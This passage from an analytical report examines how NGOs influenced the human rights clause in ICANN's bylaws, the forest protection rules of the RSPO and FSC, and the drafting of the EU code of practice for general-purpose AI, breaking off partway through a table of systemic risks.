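Milan and ten Oever studied how the debate had changed by running software over the archive of the constituency's main mailing list and grouping members by the date of their first email. They also analysed the language of selected emails and drew on their own participation in ICANN since 2013. They found that early members mostly defended free speech against trademark claims. A second cohort, from about 2009, added privacy, due process, and social and economic rights. From 2014, newcomers such as EFF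 and Access Now referred explicitly to human rights and looked for chances to write them into ICANN's rules. Milan and ten Oever link this last wave to the Snowden revelations, NETmundial and, above all, the end of US oversight.

The mailing list shows how the advocates' language changed, but not whether they persuaded the Board or the companies. The researchers were also studying their own campaign. Niels ten Oever, then at ARTICLE 19, chaired the working party, and Stefania Milan represented non-commercial users on the policy council. The drafts and minutes from 2015 and 2016 are better evidence of influence.

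### How the promise narrowed

A working group from across the ICANN community drafted the new accountability rules. Its lawyers advised that the end of the US contract would have no significant effect on ICANN's human rights obligations, so the group had no legal need to add a human rights clause. According to ICANN's *Annex 06* (2016), the group wanted one anyway because the US had asked for a plan that would keep the internet open, which included free expression.

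An early draft of the commitment offered two versions, one to respect only free expression and the free flow of information, and another to respect all internationally recognised human rights. ICANN's working group received 23 comments. Seven favoured the broad version, three favoured the narrow one, and eight warned against widening ICANN's mission. Six favoured relying on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but a drafting subgroup decided by 17 to 5 in a poll not to name any document.

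The third draft, in ICANN's *Annex 06* (2015), promised that "ICANN will respect internationally recognized Human Rights" within its mission and operations. A separate sentence ruled out any duty to "protect or enforce" rights beyond what the law might require. The reference to law therefore applied only to this duty, not to the promise to respect rights. In *Request for comments on ICANN's CCWG Accountability draft proposal*, Ten Oever circulated a sample comment for NGOs that called the text "clear and balanced".

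The Board wanted to define the human rights commitment before making it. ICANN's lawyers feared many human rights claims under its independent review process, which outsiders can use to challenge the Board's decisions. On 26 January 2016 the Board proposed that the bylaws require only further work on human rights. The minutes, ICANN's *CCWG ACCT Meeting #80*, record ten Oever's objection that this ignored the community's work. A Swiss government representative also backed the working group's text, and the group's lawyer said the Board had given no concrete examples of the risks. The chair of the discussion concluded that the group would go ahead unless the Board came back with something convincing.

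Nine days later the Board accepted a commitment but reworded it. In ICANN's *Board comments on Recommendation 6*, Bruce Tonkin, the Board's liaison to the group, explained that a phrase meant to shield ICANN's business partners might instead oblige ICANN to police them. The group accepted the new text, and the Board adopted the final bylaws in May 2016. The table breaks the clause into its parts.

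| Limit in the bylaws | Effect | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| "within the scope of its Mission" | Human rights cannot justify work beyond ICANN's technical role | The working group, from its early drafts, and many commenters |
| A "Core Value" | ICANN can balance human rights against other values, such as competition; its "Commitments", by contrast, are binding | The Board, in February 2016 |
| "as required by applicable law" | ICANN has to respect only those rights that a law already obliges it to respect | Unclear: the phrase is in the Board's text, but the group had discussed it before |
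| No obligation outside the mission or beyond applicable law | Repeats two of the limits above | Unclear: added after February, when lawyers for both sides were due to review the text |
| No obligation to enforce human rights against other parties | ICANN need not police registrars or website owners | Both the group and the Board |
| No force until the Board approves a framework of interpretation | Delays the clause | The Board wanted definitions first; the group had suggested a one-year deadline for them |

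ICANN would probably not have adopted any such clause in 2016 without the advocates. The group's lawyers had found no gap to fill, and the Board was still resisting in January. Governments also helped the advocates, as did the timing. Tonkin wrote that the Board had chosen this option to help conclude the negotiations on the accountability rules, and the US would not hand over control until those rules were ready.

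### One clause, several readings

Participants immediately disagreed about the Board's text. Nigel Roberts called it "an effective nullity", arguing that human rights law binds only governments and public authorities, so ICANN was merely promising to obey the law. Roberts added that the wording would allow ICANN to adopt policies that always put property rights above free expression. Tonkin replied that applicable law already covers some rights, such as freedom from slavery, and that the next stage of work would determine which others should apply to ICANN. Tatiana Tropina, a lawyer in the group, called the text a huge step forward, though she was not "crazily happy" with it. Ten Oever thanked everyone for reaching consensus.

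Ten Oever (2019), in *Productive Contestation, Civil Society, and Global Governance*, argues that the clause succeeded because of this flexibility. The article treats human rights as a "boundary object", a concept that different groups can share while each understands it in its own way. Companies, governments and NGOs could interpret human rights to suit their own interests and still negotiate over a single text. The emails of February 2016 support this explanation, but they also show that the group had postponed its main disagreement, which left much to whoever interpreted the clause.

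### What the framework of interpretation settled

A subgroup published its proposed framework in April 2017. ICANN (2017) concluded that treaties create obligations only for states and that only rights "required by applicable law" are relevant under the clause, although Tonkin had expected this stage to identify rights beyond those in applicable law. Under the framework, the Universal Declaration "can guide" ICANN's decisions, and the bodies that make policy "could consider" human rights impact assessments, which examine how a policy would affect people's rights. ARTICLE 19's paper had recommended using the UN guiding principles to interpret the clause, but the subgroup reached no consensus on doing so.

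Some commenters asked for more, but the subgroup refused to consider changes to "applicable law" because they would mean amending the bylaws, according to its notes in ICANN's *Human Rights Meeting #27* (2017). It gave the same reason for refusing to replace "could" with "should" in a sentence about using human rights declarations, even though that sentence was in the framework, not the bylaws. Advocates had accepted the Board's wording in 2016 partly because they could interpret it later, but by 2017 the subgroup was using that wording as its reason to reject a broader interpretation.

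The subgroup adopted its final report by full consensus in September 2017. ICANN's supporting organisations and its committee of governments approved the framework in October 2018, and the Board approved it in November 2019. The clause therefore took effect about three and a half years after the Board adopted it.

### Whether the clause creates an obligation

Zalnieriute argues in *Human Rights Rhetoric in Global Internet Governance* that the new clause carries "little, if any, legal weight". The argument rests on the phrase "applicable law". International human rights law generally binds states, not private corporations, and national human rights laws mostly bind public bodies. Even the US Bill of Rights does not apply to ICANN. There are exceptions, such as laws on data protection, discrimination and working conditions, but ICANN would have to obey those without the clause.

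Zalnieriute also considers the clause weaker than an existing promise in ICANN's founding articles, which commit it to conform to relevant principles of international law and applicable international conventions. Zalnieriute thinks ICANN has been reluctant to honour that promise, so the new one may be little more than a "veneer" to improve its image as US oversight ended, which fits the legitimation account.

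Zalnieriute favours binding international obligations for private bodies such as ICANN, and so judges the clause by a demanding standard. But the point about applicable law doesn't depend on that standard, because ICANN's own community interpreted the phrase in much the same way in the framework it wrote.

Privacy advocates had campaigned against ICANN's WHOIS policy for years. They had also won a human rights commitment in its bylaws, but the obligation that protected people's data came from the GDPR, a law ICANN had no part in writing. In 2018 EPAG, a German registrar, stopped collecting some WHOIS data, believing that the collection would breach the GDPR. ICANN went to court to make EPAG continue, and German courts repeatedly refused, finding that ICANN did not need all the data for its stated purposes.

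Even if Zalnieriute is right, the clause may have one legal use, as the basis for an independent review. Nobody could bring a review on the human rights clause alone until the Board approved the framework. That bar no longer applies to decisions made since the clause took effect, so the claims that ICANN's lawyers feared are now possible. A claimant would still have to identify a law that requires ICANN to respect the right in question, and someone who could do that might sue under that law instead. But for someone abroad, an independent review might be easier to bring than a lawsuit against a Californian corporation.

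### What advocates have done with it

A clause with little legal weight can still be useful if it changes how an organisation makes decisions. Milan and ten Oever expected the next stage of work to produce a tool for assessing how ICANN's policies and operations affect human rights. Advocates could then cite the clause when asking ICANN to use the tool.

Some of this has happened. ICANN's list of its human rights work includes an internal impact assessment by an outside consultant, which it published in May 2019. The clause took effect six months later, so it did not oblige ICANN to carry out the assessment, though debate about the clause may have encouraged it. In October 2019 the working party that ARTICLE 19 had chaired published a design for assessments of new domain name policies. The non-commercial groups have also worked on a human rights checklist for policy working groups, according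 to ICANNWiki's *Cross Community Working Party on ICANN's Corporate and Social Responsibility*.

Progress has been slow in policy making, where it matters most. In September 2024, almost five years after the Board approved the framework, the community was still discussing how to put the clause into practice, according to ICANN's list. The working party was trying to start discussions about the "possibility" of building impact assessments into policy making. The list mentions no policy that ICANN changed or dropped because of the clause. Ten Oever had also become more pessimistic. *Productive Contestation* presents the clause as a success for civil society, but ten Oever's later thesis, *Wired norms*, concludes that internet governance resists norms such as human rights when they might hamper connections between networks.

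A committee of the council for generic domains made the most concrete proposal on ICANN's list. It recommended adding a human rights checklist to the council's templates and letting the council request an impact assessment if a working group had paid too little attention to human rights. This would give advocates a regular occasion to raise the issue before the council adopts a policy. According to ICANN's summary, however, the council would not have to request an assessment or act on its findings.

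## Palm oil and forest certification: NGOs with votes

ICANN's Board could reword a human rights clause that non-commercial groups had helped to write. At the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) and the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), NGOs vote on the standard itself, alongside companies that have to follow it. Both bodies let growers and forest managers sell their goods as certified if outside auditors find that they meet the standard. The RSPO certifies about a fifth of the world's palm oil. By 2014 the FSC had certified about 183 million hectares of forest in 80 countries, according to the environmental news site Mongabay (2014).

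Environmental groups won strict forest protections at the FSC in 2014 and at the RSPO in 2018. Both bodies have since revised these protections and seem to have loosened some of them. Most votes on the NGO side were for the revisions.

### Who can pass or block a change

The RSPO divides its voting members into seven sectors. Under RSPO's *The Statutes of The Roundtable On Sustainable Palm Oil* (2024), growers hold 25% of the votes. Processors and traders, consumer goods manufacturers, retailers, banks and investors, environmental NGOs and social NGOs hold 12.5% each. FSC's *Statuts* (2025) divide the votes equally among its economic, environmental and social chambers. The social chamber includes trade unions and Indigenous organisations as well as NGOs.

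| | RSPO | FSC |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on the NGO side | 25% | 66.7%, counting the whole social chamber |
| Votes on the company side | 75% | 33.3% |
| Needed to pass a change | More than 50% | Two-thirds of all votes and a majority in every chamber |
| Can the NGO side pass a change alone? | No | No |
| Can it block one alone? | No | Yes |
| Can the company side pass a change alone? | Yes | No |

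NGOs hold 25% of the vote at the RSPO, so if they vote together they need another 25% to reach half. If two of the smaller company sectors join them, the vote is tied and the chair decides. A third sector would take them to 62.5%. Abstentions count toward the total, so they have the same effect as votes against. NGOs cannot propose a resolution to the assembly by themselves, because members' proposals need backers from at least three sectors and NGOs make up only two.

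NGOs have more power on the RSPO's Board, where they hold four of the 16 seats. The Board decides by consensus and normally puts new standards to a vote of the members, so one NGO can hold up a text before the vote. But members from three sectors could take a proposal to the assembly themselves.

The sector weights also give some members far more voting power than others. According to RSPO's *Summary Report and Voting Results of the 22nd General Assembly (GA22)* (2025), 14 environmental NGOs and two banks voted in November 2025. Each group had 12.5% of the votes, so one bank counted for as much as seven environmental NGOs. Earlier assemblies seem to have counted each member equally. The Star's *Oil Palm Growers Fail To Block Adoption of New RSPO Principles* (2013) reported that growers tried to stop a revised standard in April 2013 and lost by 210 votes to 6. Growers made up only 15.4% of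 the members then, so the present weights suit them better.

The FSC's rules make change much harder. A motion needs more than half the votes in each of three equally weighted chambers and two-thirds of the votes overall. If 51% of the environmental chamber and 51% of the social chamber support a motion, it needs 98% of the economic chamber, because the three percentages must add up to at least 200. Half the votes in any one chamber, a sixth of the total, can block a motion. Each chamber splits its votes equally between members from the global North and South, so the northern environmental members could block a motion on their own.

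Companies have the same veto in the economic chamber. The FSC's rules therefore favour whoever wants to keep the current text. NGOs can defend a protection they have already won, but they can't extend it unless most of the economic chamber agrees.

### How the RSPO came to ban deforestation

The 2013 standard barred growers from clearing primary forest, as the RSPO had done since 2005. According to Innovation Forum, a business sustainability publisher, it still let them clear secondary forest (forest that has grown back after earlier disturbance) and plant on peat less than three metres deep.

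Campaigners had meanwhile been pressing the companies that trade and use palm oil. In December 2013 Wilmar, the largest trader, adopted a policy of "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" that also covered its suppliers. Other traders and consumer brands made similar promises. To apply them, companies needed a way to tell which vegetation counted as forest. NGOs and producers developed the High Carbon Stock Approach, which sorts vegetation into classes by how much carbon it stores and how far it has regrown. Growers must protect the forest classes and may plant on degraded land.

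The RSPO began revising its standard again with these policies in place. The process included two 60-day public consultations, 18 face-to-face events in 13 countries and six meetings of a task force. The second draft adopted the High Carbon Stock Approach but contained a large exception. In July 2018 more than 60 NGOs, including Greenpeace, Oxfam and the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), objected in an open letter, which appears in Mighty Earth's *Over 60 NGOs call for stronger reforms to the Roundtable* (2018).

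The exception was for countries with high forest cover, such as Gabon, Liberia and Papua New Guinea. A strict ban on clearing leaves little room for new farms in a country that is mostly forest, and communities there may want to develop land they have customary rights to. The draft would have allowed some clearing of secondary forest in countries with more than 60% forest cover, for community development and for "legacy cases", in which a plantation company already had an interest in the land.

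The NGOs accepted that communities needed some flexibility, but wanted to confine it to landscapes with 80% forest cover, the definition used in the High Carbon Stock Approach. They also wanted the RSPO to agree the details with the group that runs the approach. They feared that plantation companies would use the community exemption for themselves. Their other requests included changing the aim of the clause from "reducing" to "halting" deforestation, and setting dates for companies to withdraw from peatland they had already drained.

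The NGOs got much of what they wanted on forests. According to the RSPO's *No Deforestation Task Force (NDTF)*, criterion 7.12 of the final standard requires use of the High Carbon Stock Approach to halt deforestation. The RSPO postponed the exception for countries with high forest cover and left a joint steering group to write a special procedure for them. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in *New RSPO Principles and Criteria released* (2018) that the normal approach would apply in those countries until the RSPO endorsed the procedure, so any delay would leave the stricter rule in force.

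EIA identified other gaps. Growers that had already submitted an assessment of a site's conservation value did not have to look for high-carbon-stock forest there, even if they cleared the land after November 2018. Nobody knew how many hectares this affected. Certified mills could also keep accepting fruit from illegal sources for up to three years if they bought it indirectly.

RSPO members adopted the standard unanimously on 15 November 2018. Greenpeace wanted companies to comply immediately instead of after a year's transition, and RAN said a strong standard was "meaningless without enforcement". Both objected to when and how the RSPO would apply the rules, which suggests that the text itself had moved a long way towards what they wanted.

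### Whether members or buyers produced the ban

NGOs were voting members of the RSPO both in 2013, when its revised standard still allowed growers to clear secondary forest, and in 2018, when a new revision banned it. The main change between the two revisions was that large buyers adopted no-deforestation policies. This comparison is rough because other things changed too, including the science of measuring forest carbon, but it suggests that NGO membership alone could not have produced the ban.

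The NGOs behind the July letter seem to have thought so too. A grower could outvote an NGO but couldn't easily ignore its customers, and the NGOs addressed the letter to consumer goods companies as well as RSPO members. They asked the companies to demand a standard that matched the companies' own published policies, and to make their suppliers submit the same comments.

RSPO members still went further than the buyers' policies by turning zero-deforestation pledges into a rule that auditors could check and that applied to certified growers that had made no pledge of their own. The Zoological Society of London, quoted by Innovation Forum, assessed 70 of the most significant palm oil producers and traders in 2018. It found that 49 had pledged zero deforestation, but only 26 expected all their suppliers to do the same, and only 24 could show how they monitored the loss of ecosystems.

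NGOs also helped to interpret the rule. In January 2019 the RSPO's Board set up a task force to write guidance on criterion 7.12, and its environmental members came from WWF, the World Resources Institute and the Zoological Society of London. The RSPO's list shows the places for social NGOs as vacant, so having formal seats was of little use to them.

Ruysschaert and Salles, who have studied conservation NGOs' strategies towards the RSPO, ask whether these groups do better outside it. In the case of the 2018 ban, campaigners who pressed the buyers probably had more effect on whether the RSPO adopted it, while groups inside had more chance to shape its details. Growers and traders would have written the exceptions among themselves if every NGO had stayed outside, but the buyers would have had less reason to ask for a ban if all the NGOs had joined and stopped campaigning.

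### The 2024 revision

The RSPO started its next review in February 2022. A task force with members from each side met four times and worked by consensus, but left several important issues unresolved when it finished in August 2023. According to RSPO's *General Assembly 21-2B*, the steering group then told the RSPO's staff to propose solutions and make the text clearer and easier to audit. The staff published a new draft in June 2024. The multi-stakeholder group was no longer writing the text, but it and the public could still comment.

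One of the drafts removed the requirement for free, prior and informed consent, which lets Indigenous peoples and local communities refuse development on their land. The final text restored it. Eco-Business' *New RSPO rules for sustainable palm oil certification raises concern over deforestation* quotes Angus MacInnes of the Forest Peoples Programme, a human rights NGO, who believed pressure from the RSPO's social NGOs had brought it back.

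The Forest Peoples Programme had a seat on the RSPO's Board, so it has a reason to credit the insiders. But the draft shows that a weaker text was a real possibility, and such evidence is often missing when NGOs say they prevented something worse. The change also came during a process in which NGOs could withhold their agreement. The NGO Sawit Watch asked the RSPO to disclose who had wanted to remove the requirement and why. A trade publication, InfoSawit, suggested that companies found the requirement difficult to audit.

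The changes to the forest rules were harder to interpret. The table compares the two standards, using accounts from the RSPO and its critics.

| Subject | 2018 standard | 2024 standard | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How growers identify high-carbon-stock forest | They follow the High Carbon Stock Approach and its toolkit | They use a new definition based on carbon storage, and a manual containing parts of the toolkit | Probably looser |
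| Forest cleared after 15 November 2018 | Clearing high-carbon-stock forest breaks the rule | According to Greenpeace, growers may still qualify after remedy and compensation | Looser, if Greenpeace is right |
| New planting on peat | Banned | Banned | Same |
| Consent of communities | Required | Required | Same, according to the RSPO |

Greenpeace objected to the new definition because it compares the carbon in a forest with the carbon that oil palms planted in its place might accumulate. Young or damaged forest could fail this test even though it would recover if left alone. RAN was concerned that growers no longer had to follow the whole toolkit, which sets strict requirements for every stage of a new plantation.

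RSPO (2024) called Greenpeace's account inaccurate, saying that stopping deforestation was still a key criterion and that the revision only refined the method. The new text refers explicitly to an assessment manual which, according to the RSPO, includes the "fundamental components" of the toolkit. The RSPO also said that the requirements for consent were no weaker.

The RSPO's defence is convincing on consent but less so on forests. It told Eco-Business that the revision recognised the "aspirational nature" of the 2018 conservation and climate indicators and addressed problems in implementing them. When an organisation rewrites a rule because members found it hard to follow, the new rule is usually easier to meet. Eco-Business noted that the RSPO did not respond to Greenpeace's point about clearing followed by compensation. Still, the manual may lead assessors to protect much the same forest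 as before, and only assessments under the new standard can show whether it does.

RAN also complained that after five years the RSPO had still not written the community safeguards that its exception for heavily forested areas was supposed to contain. Members had postponed this issue to reach agreement in 2018, and it was still unsettled in 2024.

### How NGOs voted on it

Members adopted the 2024 standard on 13 November with 96.18% of the weighted vote; 2.74% voted against it and 1.08% abstained. NGOs hold 25% of the vote, so even if all the opposition and abstentions came from them, about 85% of their voting weight would still have gone in favour. WWF, the World Resources Institute, Both ENDS and the Forest Peoples Programme were on the Board that proposed the standard.

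The critics and the voters were therefore mostly different organisations. NGOs inside the RSPO had spent more than two years on the revision and had recovered the consent clause, so they may have judged the whole package acceptable. They may also have thought that rejecting it would achieve little. Greenpeace and RAN judged the forest clauses on their own, against the 2018 text.

A year later, Fedepalma, Colombia's federation of palm growers, and four other member organisations proposed postponing the date when the standard would become mandatory. They argued in RSPO's *General Assembly 22-2D* that important tools and documents were still missing. The resolution passed on 5 November 2025 with 58.94% in favour and 36.57% against. The new date is 31 May 2026, six months later than planned (RSPO, 2025).

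The RSPO did not publish how each sector voted. But NGOs hold 25% of the votes, so at least 11.57 percentage points of the opposition came from companies or banks. NGOs and their allies still had too few votes to stop the delay. At the FSC, where a motion needs two-thirds, it would have failed with the same percentages.

### The FSC's rule on intact forests

Intact forest landscapes are areas of forest of at least 50,000 hectares without roads or other signs of industry. They store a lot of carbon and shelter species that avoid people. In 2014 Greenpeace International proposed Motion 65 to protect them in FSC-certified forests. One of the motion's two seconders came from AMATA, a Brazilian timber company, according to its text in FSC's *High Conservation Value 2 (HCV2)* (2014).

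Greenpeace had campaigned on the issue for the previous year, and at the assembly in Seville it showered members with leaves, according to FSC's account of the meeting. Members had proposed 96 motions, of which 32 reached a vote and 19 passed. Motion 65 was one of the 19, with over 90% support according to Mongabay. If that figure is the weighted result, less than 10% of the weighted vote was against the motion, so at least 70% of the economic chamber must have voted for it.

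Companies may have found the motion easier to support because it left so much open. It required the groups that write national standards to protect the "vast majorities" of intact forest landscapes, but they could allow limited development where this had clear long-term benefits. The motion set a precise rule only for countries that had no suitable standard by the end of 2016, where forest managers would have to protect a core area of at least 80% of the intact forest on the land they managed.

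The table follows the rule into the standards. It draws mainly on a discussion paper by FSC (2022).

| Year | Document | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Motion 65 | Protect the vast majority, or 80% by default |
| 2017 | Advice note | Affect no more than 20% of the intact forest on the managed land, and shrink no landscape below 50,000 hectares |
| 2018 | International indicators | Protect 80% by default; national groups may adapt this |
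| 2019 | Guidance from the Board | National standards may go down to just over 50% if there is evidence that 80% is not best for conservation |
| 2025 | Motion 45 | Replace fixed percentages with measured results |

The rule took effect three years after the vote and began to weaken two years later. The FSC's paper also refers to a Russian standard with protection levels of 80%, 50% or 30%, depending on the landscape and how people use it. Under the FSC's statutes, the Board and staff may not modify a motion once members have passed it. Motion 65 had left the details to national groups, so the 2019 guidance may have complied, although just over half of a forest is hardly the "vast majority" of it.

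NGO representatives could probably have stopped the guidance. The English version of FSC's statutes in force in 2014 required at least two board members from each chamber to support a decision if the Board couldn't reach consensus. If this rule still applied in 2019, at least two of the four environmental board members accepted the lower figure. According to the *IFL discussion paper* (2025), some environmental members thought Motion 65 had never been implemented as intended.

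### Greenpeace International leaves

Greenpeace International helped found the FSC in 1993. In March 2018 it announced that it would not renew its membership, though some Greenpeace national offices stayed. It said that certification worked in some places but that the FSC applied its standards inconsistently, especially in regions where governments protect forests poorly. It no longer trusted the label to guarantee enough protection.

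When Greenpeace International left, its voting power passed to the other environmental groups, because the environmental chamber holds a third of the votes however many members it has. Those groups were on average more willing to stay and compromise. Greenpeace also lost the right to propose motions, and could no longer negotiate as a member when others wanted to revise Motion 65.

Greenpeace stayed outside the FSC and in 2021 published a comparison of certification schemes. According to Eco-Business, the comparison rated the RSPO as the strongest but concluded that no scheme, including the FSC, had prevented continuing deforestation and human rights abuses. There is no sign that Greenpeace's exit made the FSC's rules stricter, and the next two major changes to forest protection mostly loosened them.

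The first of these was Motion 37, which members passed in 2022. Until then, the FSC had generally refused to certify plantations on land converted from natural forest after November 1994. The motion moved the cut-off to the end of 2020. Companies responsible for conversion between the two dates can now seek certification, but they must first remedy the environmental and social harm.

The new cutoff date is 26 years later and so more lenient, but the duty to remedy harm is new. Under the old rule, a company that had converted forest in 2005 couldn't get a certificate for that land, so it had little reason to restore anything. The new rule gives it an incentive to repair some of the damage. How much this helps depends on how strictly the FSC defines an adequate remedy. Companies might also expect the date to move again, which would weaken the deterrent against converting forest now.

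### NGOs help to replace their own rule

Timber companies and some governments had opposed Motion 65 from early on. In 2017 members asked for regional studies of its effects, and consultants examined the Congo Basin, Brazil, Canada and Russia. FSC's paper reports two main findings. Certified forests contained only 0.6% to 7% of the intact forest in the surrounding landscapes, so even full compliance would protect little of the total. The rule would also threaten the economic viability of certification in the medium to long term.

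The timber association ATIBT argued in *FSC GA* (2025) that some companies would have had to set aside more than half of their land and that others had already given up their certificates. ATIBT represents tropical timber companies, so it has an interest in a looser rule. But Joeri Zwerts, a conservation scientist at Utrecht University and an individual member of the environmental chamber, made a similar case. He argued that if a government has assigned a forest for logging and an FSC company stays away, an uncertified company or illegal loggers will go in. Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* cites his finding that certification benefits gorillas, elephants and other large mammals in Gabon and the Republic of Congo.

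Zwerts proposed Motion 45 to replace fixed percentages with rules based on results. The FSC would measure the condition of a forest, such as its wildlife and how well its parts connect, and companies would have to respond if monitoring showed damage. FSC's *Moving Beyond Fixed Thresholds to Outcome-Based Conservation for Intact Forest Landscapes (IFLs)* (2025) lists seconders from the economic and social chambers, and WWF also supported the motion. Zwerts amended it during the assembly in Panama, which required signatures from at least ten members of each chamber under the rules of procedure in FSC (2025).

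The motion passed in October 2025 by what both ATIBT and the university call an overwhelming majority. It needed more than half of the votes cast in the environmental chamber, so environmental members could have blocked the repeal of their best-known victory but chose not to.

Experience may have persuaded them. The studies gave them reasons to doubt that the 80% rule protected much forest, and Zwerts spent six months revising the motion with Indigenous peoples, trade unions and NGOs. Or the companies' threat to leave may have swayed them. Zwerts said it had become clear at the assembly that without the motion the FSC would quickly lose all relevance in the Amazon. Both may be true, since a member who believed the threat would also have to conclude that the old rule couldn't protect forests there.

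The threat is a real problem for voluntary schemes, but companies could make the same argument against a threshold of 50%, or against any monitoring that costs them money. Whether Motion 45 weakened protection depends on the indicators, which the FSC still had to define after the vote. A demanding test of wildlife and forest condition could restrict logging more than a percentage would, while a vague one would let companies log in areas that the old default rule had closed to them.

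### What equal votes cannot equalise

Moog, Spicer and Böhm (2015) concluded in *The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* that, over its first two decades, the FSC had brought different groups together to write forestry standards but had failed to transform commercial forestry or stop tropical deforestation. They attributed the failure partly to market forces and companies' greater resources, which limit what NGOs can achieve even with a third of the votes. Frustrated NGOs may leave, which damages the scheme's legitimacy. Greenpeace International's exit in 2018 fits this prediction.

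Their criticism is mainly about what happens in forests, and a standard can be strict even if few companies adopt it. However, the history of Motion 65 suggests that market forces also affect the text of the standard. Companies lost nothing by voting for a broad commitment in 2014. When that commitment became a specific limit on how much they could log, they could give up their certificates, and no majority in the assembly could make them stay. Environmental NGOs could leave too, but that would not have stopped the companies from logging.

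Buyers can change this balance. In 2018, large customers already demanded deforestation-free palm oil, so a grower that left the RSPO to avoid the new rule risked losing sales. FSC's 2022 paper reports that the label had proven commercial value for pulp and paper but not yet strong value for solid wood. Tropical timber companies therefore had less to lose by leaving, so NGOs found it harder to resist their objections to the 80% rule.

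## The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's code for general-purpose AI covers models that can serve many purposes, such as those behind ChatGPT. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. About 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia could comment on three drafts. Unlike NGOs at the RSPO and the FSC, they had no vote on the text, and the experts decided which comments to adopt.

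Experts drafted this code, whereas companies wrote the EU's first disinformation code. The experts added notes to their second and third drafts explaining what they had changed, often hinting at who had asked for the changes. These notes make changes to this code easier to trace than changes to most others, at least until the final round.

### What the AI Act leaves to the code

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. All providers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of the most capable models have four more duties, which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reprints. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect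 the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Few companies build such models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, cited an estimate of about 25 models in March 2025 and reported that the drafters expected the rules to matter to 5 to 15 companies at any time.

Under Article 56, the AI Office must facilitate the drafting of codes that spell out these duties and identify the systemic risks. The office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then judge whether a code is adequate. The Commission can also give a code general validity across the EU. Signing is voluntary, but Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) point out in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a provider that does not sign must show that its own methods work equally well, which takes more effort.

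Much of the argument over the drafts concerned the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon easily fits the definition, since weaker models can't do that. Discrimination is a harder case because, although the definition mentions fundamental rights, weak models discriminate too.

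### Who could talk to the drafters

The AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs and divided them among four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt respectively with assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them inside companies. The chairs and vice-chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

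Participants had little time to respond. The European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) gave them two weeks and promised that the final code would reflect the submissions "as far as possible". They had four weeks over Christmas for the second draft and 19 days for the third.

Access to the drafters was unequal. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that draws on insider interviews and lobby papers. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported list of invited organisations.

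The other 350 or so organisations took part in working group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand on an online platform, where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments during the meetings, only react with emojis. The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants so that it could find allies, but did not get one. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the minutes of the provider workshops never reached the other participants, despite a commitment to share them.

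Civil society groups had long wanted their own workshop, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs planned to invite them to one. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 recalled that, at the workshop, participants learned only minor changes were still possible.

Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same channels. The Commission's own announcements of dedicated provider workshops contradict this. A better defence is that the AI Act gives providers the stronger role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

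Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. This was true by headcount, as the providers on the workshop list were fewer than a tenth of the organisations that the AI Office had approved. But industry as a whole, including companies that don't build models, supplied nearly half of the participants and civil society only 11%, according to EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, a critique by a network of democracy organisations. Headcount also mattered less than usual because nobody voted. The providers had more direct contact with the people who wrote the text, and only they could refuse to sign it.

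### What the feedback figures show

In December 2025 a researcher, Mateus Carvalho, asked the Commission for the submissions in order to study how civil society had contributed. The Commission asked Carvalho to narrow the request to 15 documents. Their correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents, gives approximate numbers of the forms the Commission held. The table compares these with the totals the drafters published.

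| Round | Drafters' total | General forms in the file | Forms for the working group on risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | 427 | 427 | None listed |
| First draft | 354 | 354 | None listed |
| Second draft | 336 | 229 | 150 |
| Third draft | None published with the drafts | 158 | 107 |

The number of general forms fell from 354 to 229 and then to 158, but participants may not have lost interest. The Commission counted working-group forms separately in the later rounds, and one organisation may have completed several forms. The drafters' own total for the second draft was almost as high as for the first. None of the figures shows how many forms came from NGOs.

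NGOs found it hard to keep up with the process. Many relied on one or two people to follow all of it, and one participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology firms have more policy staff than all the civil society groups combined.

The consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS supported the AI Office. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the three organisations reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. All three had ties to model providers. For example, Microsoft had given Wavestone a partner award, and Google and Meta were corporate members of CEPS. Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation cites no summary that misrepresented a comment, but participants had no way to check whether the summaries were accurate.

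### How the list of systemic risks changed

Every provider of a highly capable model must assess the risks named in the code. Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that the first draft named six.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Named | Named | Named | Named |
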